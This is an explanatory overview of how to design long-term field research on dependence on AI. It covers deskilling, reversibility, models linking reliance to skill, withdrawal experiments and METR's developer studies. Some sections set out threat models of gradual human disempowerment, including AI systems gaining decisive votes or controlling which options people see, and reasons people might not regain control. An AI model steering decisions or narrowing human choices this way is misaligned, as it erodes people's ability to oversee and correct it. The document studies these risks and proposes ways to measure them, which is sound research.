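# Designing long-term field research on society's dependence on AI

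## What dependence on AI is and why it takes years to observe

A person, organization or society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when, without AI, it can no longer do some piece of work as well as it once did, and regaining the ability would be slow or expensive. Research on this dependence grew out of older studies of automation in cockpits, hospitals and accounting departments, where people sometimes discovered when a machine failed that they had forgotten how to do its job. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI writing tools, have extended the question to almost any office work.

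### Reliance, dependence and the way back

Suppose a public benefits office has forty caseworkers who for years have read claimants' files, applied the rules and written letters that grant or refuse claims and give the reasons. The office then buys an AI system that drafts the letters. The caseworkers read each draft, correct it where necessary and sign it. This is *reliance* from the first day, because the staff use an AI system's output to get a task done, whether or not they could do it alone. Reliance becomes *dependence* once it becomes hard to end, meaning that performance falls when the AI is removed and recovery takes time, money or people who no longer work there.

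Watching a benefits office on an ordinary day doesn't show how well its caseworkers would do without AI, because the letters go out either way. To find out, researchers have to switch the AI off, give the caseworkers a set of files, and count the errors and the hours. This measures *unassisted performance*, which is how well a person or an organization does a task when AI is not available. *Deskilling* is a fall in unassisted performance caused by using AI. A fall with another cause doesn't count, such as when the legislature rewrites the benefit rules or the office cuts its training budget for unrelated reasons. (Some sociologists use "deskilling" to mean a deliberate management strategy of giving work to cheaper and less skilled staff.) *Reversibility* is an organization's ability to return a function from AI to people, measured by how long this takes, what it costs and how good the work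 is afterwards.

Deskilling and dependence can occur separately. Suppose the office lets twenty caseworkers go because the AI drafts letters so quickly. The twenty who stay may write letters as well as they ever did, but the office still can't clear its caseload without the AI. Conversely, many people have lost some mental arithmetic to the calculator without much harm. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, attribute this to a reliable tool, a narrow skill and low stakes. They expect language models to be different because the skills at risk (reasoning, writing, judgment) underlie many other tasks and the models are not yet reliable at them.

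The same paper also distinguishes overreliance, a single act such as accepting a draft that is wrong, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Most established measures address overreliance. But an office whose AI never made a mistake could be as dependent as any other, even with no wrong drafts to accept.

Losing skills is not always harmful. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) treats the loss of obsolete skills as a normal drawback of any useful technology. The paper argues that problems begin when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to step in. A benefits office is in that position, because a person has to explain the refusal when a claimant appeals.

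### Person, organization, society

For an individual, dependence is the loss of a skill. An accountant in the 2023 study said that once the process is automated, one does not "start to contemplate the deep origin of things". *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a 21% fall in detection rates among endoscopists who had to work without their AI.

An organization can lose more than its employees' individual skills. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade it had used specialised software for its fixed assets, such as equipment, whose value accountants write down over the years. In 2015 management replaced the software with a general accounting system that did not automate this work, so the accountants had to calculate depreciation themselves,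 typically in a spreadsheet. They found that they had lost some of the expertise and had to relearn it. In the 2023 paper, on a firm with the same history, the researchers conclude that the organization as a whole could no longer carry out the process without the software, and that both workers and managers can fail to notice such erosion.

This is probably the closest available look at organizational dependence from the inside, but the evidence is thin. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, which began about a year after the switch. Three people in the first round brought up the lost software, and two of them did fixed-asset work themselves. The software also long predates language models. Still, the case establishes that a firm can be dependent for years without knowing it.

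In the benefits office, the equivalent losses would be the training course for new caseworkers, the supervisor who used to mark up their letters, and the binder of model decisions, none of which is part of any one caseworker's own knowledge.

A society becomes dependent on AI when the alternatives disappear. If every benefits office in the country buys its drafts from the same two or three *providers* (companies that develop or operate AI systems and hold the records of their use), a fault in one system reaches many offices at once. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this danger for hospitals, infrastructure and public safety. Less obviously, widespread use also makes recovery harder. An office that wants to return to human drafting can hire experienced people from the next town only while offices there still employ some. A study of one office, run while its neighbours still work by hand, will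 therefore underestimate how hard it would be to go back ten years later.

### From small replacements to lost influence

Nobody in this story has done anything wrong, so it doesn't fit easily into the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step of a causal chain, where a person misuses the system or the system misbehaves. They wanted analysts to also consider how technology changes the situations in which people make decisions. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and on one disputed reading this helped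 cause the war, even though the trains ran as intended.

*Structural risk*, the third kind, is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and power, without any single accident or misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment with its designers' intentions or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The benefits office meets this test because if one manager insists on human drafting, her office falls behind a caseload target that the ministry set on the assumption that everyone uses AI.

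Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks from AI into social pressures that shape AI (such as a race to release untested systems), AI systems that reshape society, and feedback loops between the two. Dependence belongs mostly in the third group. Kilian worries that organizations give up control over decisions in small steps, that the systems' outputs become the next round's inputs, and that people consider a narrower range of choices over the long term. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the boundaries of structural risk are unclear, and some researchers would include nearly every AI risk.

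*Gradual disempowerment*, the most far-reaching hypothesis of this type, holds that many small replacements of human participation could add up to a lasting loss of human influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of votes, boycotts and consumer choice, but more because they need people. States have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and firms have needed workers and customers, so both have had to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing to take part. If AI replaces human labor and thought, it removes this need, and votes, boycotts and consumer choice become less effective. The paper cites rentier states as a partial precedent, since they rely more on oil revenue than on taxes and can be less responsive to their citizens.

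This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms and ministries adopt AI because their competitors do. On this view, the economy, culture and the state also don't reliably correct one another. A government that supports people whose labor has lost its value also gains economic leverage over them.

Caseworkers in the benefits office are a small version of the implicit brake. If they find a new rule cruel, they can complain, apply it slowly or interpret it generously. An office that no longer needs caseworkers has lost that brake, even if they could all still write a perfect letter.

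Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, notes that analysts worry about societies that rely too much on very capable AI and pay less attention to the events that lead there. Spelled out, with the three levels of dependence at the start and the disempowerment argument at the end, the chain looks like this:

| Link | In the benefits office | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
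| People hand tasks to AI | Caseworkers sign AI drafts | Observed, in firm statistics and surveys |
| Unassisted performance falls, or never develops | Letters written without AI contain more errors | Observed in some occupations; speed and permanence uncertain |
| Organizations lose the staff and routines to work without AI | The training course and the supervisor's post disappear | Observed in individual cases; frequency unknown |
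| Alternatives disappear across a sector | All offices use the same few providers | Shared systems are visible; the cost of leaving them is mostly unmeasured |
| Institutions that need people less also respond to them less | Complaints and foot-dragging no longer slow a bad rule | Conjecture, by analogy with rentier states |
| Losses in economy, culture and state reinforce each other and become permanent | No office, voter or ministry can restore human decision | Conjecture |

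Even the upper rows need careful reading. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports accelerating adoption of AI in official firm statistics, but treats an economy of AI agents as a measurable pressure rather than an established fact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed real conversations with AI assistants and found users who seemed to follow complete AI scripts for personal decisions. It also found that the potential for disempowerment rose over time, but could not determine why.

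The argument is most open to attack at the step from the fourth row to the fifth. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that makes things worse, and that they picture a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organized against technologies, reinterpreted them and fought over them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but answer "not necessarily", because the same pressures act on the institutions through which people would resist. Neither side has data that would settle the disagreement. The objection still matters for research design, because a study that records only the uptake of AI, and not refusals, strikes and returns to manual work, will find a one-way process even if people are resisting.

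Dependence and disempowerment are also separate claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) models disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and it does not assume that dependence leads to this outcome. Conversely, in the scenario in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people lose their autonomy because AI takes their jobs and income, without any loss of skill. Field research on dependence can therefore test the upper half of the table and, by studying reversibility, provide some evidence on whether recovery remains possible, but it cannot confirm the whole hypothesis.

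### Why a short study would miss it

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the hope that longitudinal studies, which measure the same things repeatedly, might detect disempowerment before its worse effects arrive. These studies would have to run for years, as the benefits office example shows.

Skills that took a decade to build usually fade slowly, and they fade out of sight. A caseworker with fifteen years of drafting behind her will probably still write a sound letter after three months with the AI. As long as the system works, nothing calls on the old skill, so no one sees it go. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, likewise count harms to cognition among those that are harder to identify early. A trial of eight weeks that finds no decline is compatible with no decline ever and with a steep one in year four. (The endoscopists'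 result followed only 12 weeks of exposure, so there is no single rate to assume.)

Much of the change may come from new entrants replacing people who trained without AI, rather than from individuals losing skill. Suppose a tenth of the office's staff leaves each year, with original staff and newcomers equally likely to go. Of the forty original caseworkers, 36 remain after one year and about 14 after ten. Suppose also that the original caseworkers make 5 errors per 100 files when they work unassisted, and that newcomers, who have only ever corrected AI drafts, make 15. The office average rises from 5 errors to 6 in the first year, which a small study could easily mistake for noise. After ten years it is about 11.5, even though no one has become worse at the job. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and individuals may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over,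 so the shortfall can begin before the AI arrives.

Organizations tend to dismantle their fallbacks late. In the first year, a cautious manager keeps the old templates and perhaps a few people who draft by hand, because she doesn't trust the new system yet. She cuts them once the system has proved reliable and she needs to balance a budget. A test of reversibility in year one therefore measures an office that still has its old arrangements. We can only guess how long the delay usually is. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found little research on organizations that give up a system, and most of it dealt with why they do so rather than what follows.

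Waiting longer solves those three problems but not the fourth, which is the missing baseline. A research team that starts late can still learn something about decline, but it can't go back to measure the starting point. Once all forty caseworkers use the AI every day, no test can show how well they wrote without it the year before. Old letters in the archive help, but they don't show how long each took to write or how much a supervisor rewrote. The researchers in Finland had to reconstruct the accountants' former skill from what people remembered. Offices that still work by hand are the natural comparison, but there are fewer of them every year.

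### Long studies and research programs

In a *panel*, researchers measure the same people, firms or agencies repeatedly, and each round of data collection is a *wave*. If caseworkers in thirty benefits offices take the same drafting test every spring, the offices form a panel with yearly waves. A *cohort study* is a panel of people who share a starting point, such as a birth year or the year they started a job. Comparing caseworkers who started in 2022 with those who started in 2027 would show the effect of turnover, which an office's average score does not separate out.

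*Attrition* is the loss of participants between waves. It distorts results most when the people who drop out differ from those who stay, for instance if the caseworkers who struggle without AI stop taking the test. A *comparison group* is a set of people or organizations without the AI exposure under study, used to estimate what would have happened without that exposure. If errors rise equally in offices that never bought the system, the new benefit rules are more likely to be the cause than the AI. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when those who take part, or the tasks they submit, differ from those left out. For example, the offices that volunteer to switch off their AI for a week are probably the ones that expect to cope without it.

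A single long study, even one of ten years, answers the question its designers set at the start. When the grant ends, the team disperses and the offices' permission to use their data lapses. A research program keeps the sites, data and partners in place across many studies. It uses the same test files each spring, keeps the archive of letters from before the AI, and maintains a standing agreement with the ministry. This continuity matters more than usual because AI changes so fast. If the office replaces its drafting system with one that decides claims on its own, a program can begin a new study that month with years of baseline data, while an independent team would still be asking for access. The program also needs funding for upkeep in years when no particular study needs it.

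## Models of how reliance and skill change together

A program that tests caseworkers every spring measures how well they write without AI, but it doesn't explain why their scores change or predict where they will end up. That requires an account of how reliance and skill affect each other. Several groups published mathematical models of this in 2026. The models differ on fairly basic matters, such as whether a lost skill comes back, and nobody has estimated their parameters by following people at work. They are therefore useful as sources of hypotheses and as guides to what researchers must record to tell those hypotheses apart.

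### A fixed share of delegated work

In the simplest case, management decides what share of the letters the AI drafts. The following illustration uses invented parameters. Let s be a caseworker's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r the share of her work that she delegates. Each month her skill changes by

0.10(1 − r)(1 − s) − 0.05rs

The first term is learning, which is faster the more of the work she does herself and the more she has left to learn. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with the skill she has to lose. Her skill stops changing when the two terms are equal. This happens at a skill level of 0.89 if she delegates a fifth of her work (r = 0.2) and at 0.33 if she delegates four fifths (r = 0.8).

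Suppose the office switches from the first arrangement to the second. Her skill will eventually fall by 0.56, but only about 17% of that fall has occurred after 3 months, against 77% after 24. A three-month trial also gives almost no clue where the fall will stop. The middle row below uses the rates from the illustration, and the other two rows use different invented rates that produce nearly the same first three months:

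| Learning rate | Forgetting rate | Skill after 3 months | Skill after 24 months | Skill in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

No drafting test could distinguish 0.79 from 0.80. If measurements from before the switch show that her skill was steady at 0.89, only the middle row remains possible. Comparing offices that have long delegated different shares of their work helps less, because the level at which skill settles depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates doubled, skill would still settle at 0.89 and 0.33, but in about half the time.

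Published models use similar laws. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adopts one from Caosun and Aral, in which skill moves toward a level proportional to the share of work that people still do themselves. With the shares above, skill would settle at 80% and 20% of the worker's potential. In that model, a manager chooses the share and plans about three years ahead, so they give little weight to a loss in year five.

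### Reliance that follows performance

People often decide for themselves how much to delegate, and they change their minds as they see results. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, therefore let the delegated share change as well. Their learner has many comparable tasks, does some alone, and delegates the rest to an AI. An outside evaluator grades every result. The AI's skill is a, measured on the same scale as the person's skill, s. The evaluator's penalty is the squared distance from perfect work, so it averages (1 − s)² for the person and (1 − a)² for the AI.

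Reliance changes at the rate

κr(1 − r)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The bracket is positive when the AI does better work than the person, and then she delegates more. When she does better work than the AI, she delegates less. The constant κ sets how quickly she reacts. Her skill changes at the rate

s(1 − s)[(1 − r)(1 − s) − Δrs]

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. This bracket has the same form as the illustration above, and with Δ = 0.5 it gives the same resting points of 0.89 and 0.33. The factors in front keep r and s between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose them for their mathematical properties and do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

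If the share of work a person delegates, r, is fixed, everyone with the same r ends up with the same skill, regardless of their starting level. If r changes in response to performance, people end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or delegating everything and having no skill.

A small difference in delegation can decide between them. Suppose two caseworkers are exactly as good as the AI (s = a = 0.5) and Δ is 2, the paper's default. One delegates 30% of her letters and the other 36%. For the first, practice slightly outweighs forgetting (0.35 against 0.30). Her skill rises above the AI's, her own letters begin to earn better grades, and she delegates less, which gives her more practice. For the second, forgetting slightly outweighs practice (0.36 against 0.32), so her skill falls below the AI's, and she delegates more and practices less. At this level of skill, the dividing line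 is a share of one third. It is lower for people with less skill, which makes beginners more vulnerable, but heavy enough reliance can send even an expert into the same decline.

A better AI lowers the dividing line. In an invented data set that Huang and Vishnoi use, the AI's skill is 0.8 and the learner's is 0.7. The line is then below 10%, so someone who delegates a fifth of her tasks is already heading toward the low-skill state. As the AI approaches perfection, the line approaches zero, and small initial differences stop mattering because nearly everyone who delegates at all ends up in the low-skill state. If the model is right, researchers may only be able to observe this kind of path dependence while the AI is still mediocre at the task.

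Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI can gain from it at first but will later do worse than if she had never had it. The proof assumes that unaided practice carries everyone toward perfect skill, so that each learner would eventually have overtaken the AI. Many readers will doubt this assumption. On a task where practiced professionals level off below the AI, the learner may not end up doing worse with it, although she still loses skill.

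The effect of AI use on skill also depends heavily on whether people learn from the AI's output. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI assistance replaces effort one for one, an assumption that almost guarantees that more assistance lowers skill. Huang and Vishnoi try a variant in which the learner studies the AI's output. If she learns from it as strongly as she forgets, she keeps half the AI's skill even when she delegates everything. A caseworker who reads the AI's drafts closely might therefore keep much more skill than one who delegates just as much but only signs them.

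Workers also get practice when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose workers learn partly by doing the task themselves when the AI is down. A more reliable AI reduces both the firm's need for human skill and workers' chances to practice it.

### Whether a lost skill comes back

In the illustration with invented parameters, lost skill can always be regained. If the office returns to delegating a fifth of its work, the caseworker regains half of what she lost in about seven months. *The enrichment paradox* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that learning requires existing ability. When ability is close to zero, relearning almost stops, even after the AI is gone. In its simulations, human ability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, but requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of that ability.

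*The enrichment paradox* is also the main exception to these models' lack of data, though a weak one. It fits a forgetting rate to published results in education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, but each fit sets one rate from one observation, so it could not have failed. The paper acknowledges this. It also treats the 38% of airline pilots who failed a simulator task as a 38% fall in ability. Another fit uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The curve follows the scores well, but much else changed in schools over those years, and nearly all the data predate language models.

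The fitted rates are still useful as a warning about how often to measure skill. The endoscopists' forgetting rate is about forty times the pilots', so yearly waves might be enough for a skill like flying but far too infrequent for others.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, replace the single skill with two broad capacities that support each other. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason in unfamiliar situations, such as when no rule quite fits a claim. Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge, such as knowledge of the rules. As machines become more capable relative to people, AI changes how well each capacity sustains itself and how much it contributes to the other. These changes can be harmful or helpful. The model does not include a choice about how much to delegate.

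This allows outcomes that Huang and Vishnoi's main model rules out. In one set of calculations, AI weakens reasoning directly but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the helpful effect is smaller than the harmful one (each measured against the normal strength of the link it alters), both capacities end up lower than without AI. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. Above that, both rise, because the added knowledge supports reasoning. If a program tested its caseworkers only on their knowledge of the rules, the middle case would look like an improvement even though their reasoning had declined.

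The model also has a point of no return. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears once machine capability passes a threshold. Shortly before that threshold, people recover more and more slowly from any temporary setback. Jolakoski and colleagues caution against using slow recovery as an early warning yet, since their model leaves out differences between people and random fluctuation. They varied the AI effects over a range instead of fitting them to data, and they know of no multi-year record that would allow a fit. Some settings produce 31-year cycles in which reasoning drops below 10 on a scale where the average is 100, but these cycles should not be read as forecasts.

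A community's equivalent of a caseworker's skill is a shared stock of knowledge that individual learning maintains. MIT summarizes a model of this kind in which moderately accurate AI can do more good than harm. In the model, very accurate AI discourages so much learning that the stock of knowledge can pass a tipping point, even though each person acts sensibly.

### Who can still settle a decision

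None of the models so far can represent a case where the caseworkers keep all their skills but lose their say in decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address this loss of say, the other side of the gradual disempowerment argument, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the American research organization RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is decisive if its members, whenever they all agree, determine the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

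When three officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote, any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition, the smallest group that can settle a case. If an AI system takes one seat, the two remaining officials can still outvote it, but it settles every case on which they disagree. If AI systems take two seats, they can settle every case without the remaining official. If both run on the same model, they will probably agree most of the time, so the official's vote will rarely matter. The minimal coalition has two members in all three arrangements, so a researcher who tracked only its size would see no change.

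This is why Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people lose control. An organization can remove people from the decision, or it can give AI systems a vote, as on the appeals panel. The third way, agenda control, leaves all the votes with people but lets AI determine which options they see. The officials might choose freely between two outcomes and never learn that the system had removed a third outcome.

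Moon and Boudreaux derive from their model an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A small human committee with total power would also fit this description, so who belongs to the coalition matters as much as the fact that only one remains. Monitors can use the end state as a fixed reference point and measure how far a society is from it.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not regain power from AI. The AI systems would have to hand it back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from many interlocking decisions would be costly. Fieldwork can check at least the claims about expertise and cost. These arguments also explain Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations. They want organizations to track the membership of decisive coalitions over time, because no single step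 looks dangerous. They also want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decisions while they still have the people and routines to do it. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose.

### What a field program has to record

Together, the models require more than a count of who uses AI:

| Quantity | Why a program needs it |
|---|---|
| Share of work delegated, by type of task, and who sets it | It drives forgetting in most of the models. A manager's quota doesn't adjust to performance the way a caseworker's habit does. |
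| Unassisted performance on randomly chosen tasks | Letters that caseworkers choose to write alone are probably the ones they find easy. |
| The AI's own performance on the same tasks, and the staff's opinion of it | The gap between person and AI drives reliance. People who overrate the AI delegate too much. |
| Practice without AI, including during outages | Two offices that delegate the same share may keep very different amounts of skill. |
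| Several skills, including the handling of unfamiliar cases | Knowledge can rise while reasoning falls. |
| Reversibility (time, cost and quality) | The models differ most sharply over recovery. |
| Who can settle a decision, and which options reach them | People can lose control without losing skill. |
| How often staff override the AI, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles | Boudreaux names these as trends that might reveal a loss of control. |

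A program also has to measure all of this repeatedly and record the date of every change to the AI system, since a stronger AI should move the threshold. These data could refute the mechanism proposed by Huang and Vishnoi. They would count it as evidence against their mechanism if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled, or if a more capable AI did not lower the threshold.

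The delegated share is the easiest quantity in the table to obtain, and some proposals for tracking disempowerment rely on AI adoption alone. But adoption data don't show whether people gain or lose power by using AI. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build. A usage count would not distinguish him from a caseworker who approves AI output without checking it.

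Suppose two benefits offices each let AI draft 80% of their letters. In one, caseworkers spend the saved time on difficult claims, reject drafts that misread a file, and could go back to writing letters themselves within a month. In the other, caseworkers have two minutes per letter, and a rejected draft counts against their targets. To tell the offices apart, researchers would need to test the staff without AI, look at what happens after someone overrides it, and find out whether the office could stop using it without serious disruption. Interviews would help, because caseworkers usually know whether anyone expects them to disagree with the AI.

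Even the override rate is ambiguous, because a caseworker who never changes a draft may have an excellent AI or may have stopped reading. Researchers can learn little from the rate until they know how many of the drafts were wrong. RAND's coalition measures have a similar weakness, because an official who approves everything still counts as a full member of the panel. Researchers therefore need to know who holds a vote and whether they sometimes use it to object.

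## Experiments and interruptions that remove AI

The surest way to learn what caseworkers can do without AI is to take it away, but the result means little without a comparison group that never had it. In a *withdrawal test*, researchers randomly split a group in two and give one half an AI system for a while. They then remove it and give both halves the same tasks. Because the split was random, the halves should have been about equally skilled at the start, so a gap in unassisted performance at the end suggests that the AI caused it.

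Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, put this comparison into a formula. Let Y be the quality of the outcome at time t. What they call the skilling effect is the average of

Y(AI at every decision before t, none at t) − Y(no AI at any decision up to t)

Suppose caseworkers who never had the AI get 90 letters in 100 right. Colleagues who have used it for two years get 96 right with it and 84 on the day it is removed. The skilling effect is 84 − 90 = −6. A manager whose whole staff uses the AI sees only the fall from 96 to 84. She can't tell that half of it is the help the AI normally provides (96 against 90) and half is missing skill (84 against 90).

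People who use AI can score lower than people who don't without having lost any skill. If both groups started at 84, and the group without AI reached 90 through practice while the AI group stayed at 84, the effect is −6 although nobody got worse. Researchers need a test from before the AI arrived to distinguish deskilling from learning that never happened.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people change with repeated use of the system.

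### Tests that last minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online withdrawal tests with 1,222 people in all. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant was preloaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?" The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. A session took about 13 minutes. The second test repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension.

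| Test | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / never AI | Skipped, after AI / never AI | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

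The effect in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second test, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the effect fell by more than half. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

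How people used the AI seems to matter, although the evidence for this is weaker. In the second test, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But those who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%. An AI they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at them or more motivated to begin with, even though a short pretest found no significant difference. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

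In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer to real work. They recruited 52 programmers with at least a year of Python experience to learn Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half could use an AI assistant (GPT-4o) that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employs Tamkin, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (Cohen's d = 0.738). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

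The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A plausible reason is that programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Screen recordings suggest that people who asked the AI to explain things scored better than those who had it do the work, but the groups were small. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, with two to seven people in each.

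In a later experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants made more requests to a simulated AI assistant when requests cost less, and those who made requests did worse once the assistant was gone. Participants chose whether to make requests, so their worse performance could partly reflect existing differences between those who did and those who didn't. Still, researchers can use price to change how much people rely on AI without forbidding anyone to use it.

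None of these experiments can establish lasting deskilling. The people in the fraction tests could already do fractions and would not have forgotten how in fifteen minutes. The AI more likely affected how much they practiced that day and how willing they were to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, working alone feels slower and more tiring. Because they tested people immediately after removing the AI, they say they can't tell whether that feeling would be gone the next morning or build up over years of daily use. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they tried, and could skip a problem without penalty, which a caseworker with a claimant waiting can't do. The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and some might have caught up in an afternoon if their next job had required it.

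Tests with longer delays have produced conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In one, with 120 participants, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, a plain chatbot tutor lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions did not detectably lower them. Fan concludes that these studies are too small and too tied to their settings to support a claim about whole populations in either direction.

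These studies also deal mostly with students. Testing people after 45 days shows whether a deficit lasts that long, but not how five years of delegating work to AI would affect someone who already knew the job.

To study longer exposure, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge". In the benefits office, some caseworkers would have the AI throughout and some would never have it. A third group would start without it and receive it at different dates, and a fourth would start with it and lose it at different dates. Each later removal date gives another estimate of the skilling effect, after a longer period of use. These estimates are less precise because the design spreads the same number of people over many arms. The design also assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial, which no office could promise for five years. Some caseworkers would also have to agree to go without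 the AI for the whole trial.

### METR's vanishing comparison group

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has struggled to get that agreement. Its first study of software developers ran from February to June 2025. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had sped them up.

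In August 2025 METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) reports that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

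Selection bias affected both who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on five of them and six hours on the other five, so it cuts her total time by 35%. If she submits only the first five, because she doesn't want to do the others by hand, METR measures a saving of 10%. A developer who declines to take part removes all her tasks from the sample, and the keenest users of AI have the most reason to decline.

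METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the real speedup. That depends on developers being roughly right about where AI helps, and in the first study they were wrong even about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. Still, developers who hold back a 20-hour job are probably right that AI would help with it. One developer had already kept important or daunting tasks out of the first round for fear of drawing "no AI" (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). By late 2025, more developers were doing this.

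Other problems probably bias the results in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slower ones, the average time for work without AI is too low. Developers who ran AI agents in the background while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who stayed away at $50 might have taken part for $150, and because the pay and the AI tools changed together, the data cannot fully separate their effects. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that developers stayed away mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. A future study could offer developers randomly assigned rates and record how many accept at each. This would separate the two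 causes and also show how much developers would need to be paid to work without AI.

A comparison group can fail even when no one refuses to take part. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Checking recordings was feasible for a session of about an hour, but it would hardly be feasible for a year of someone's office work.

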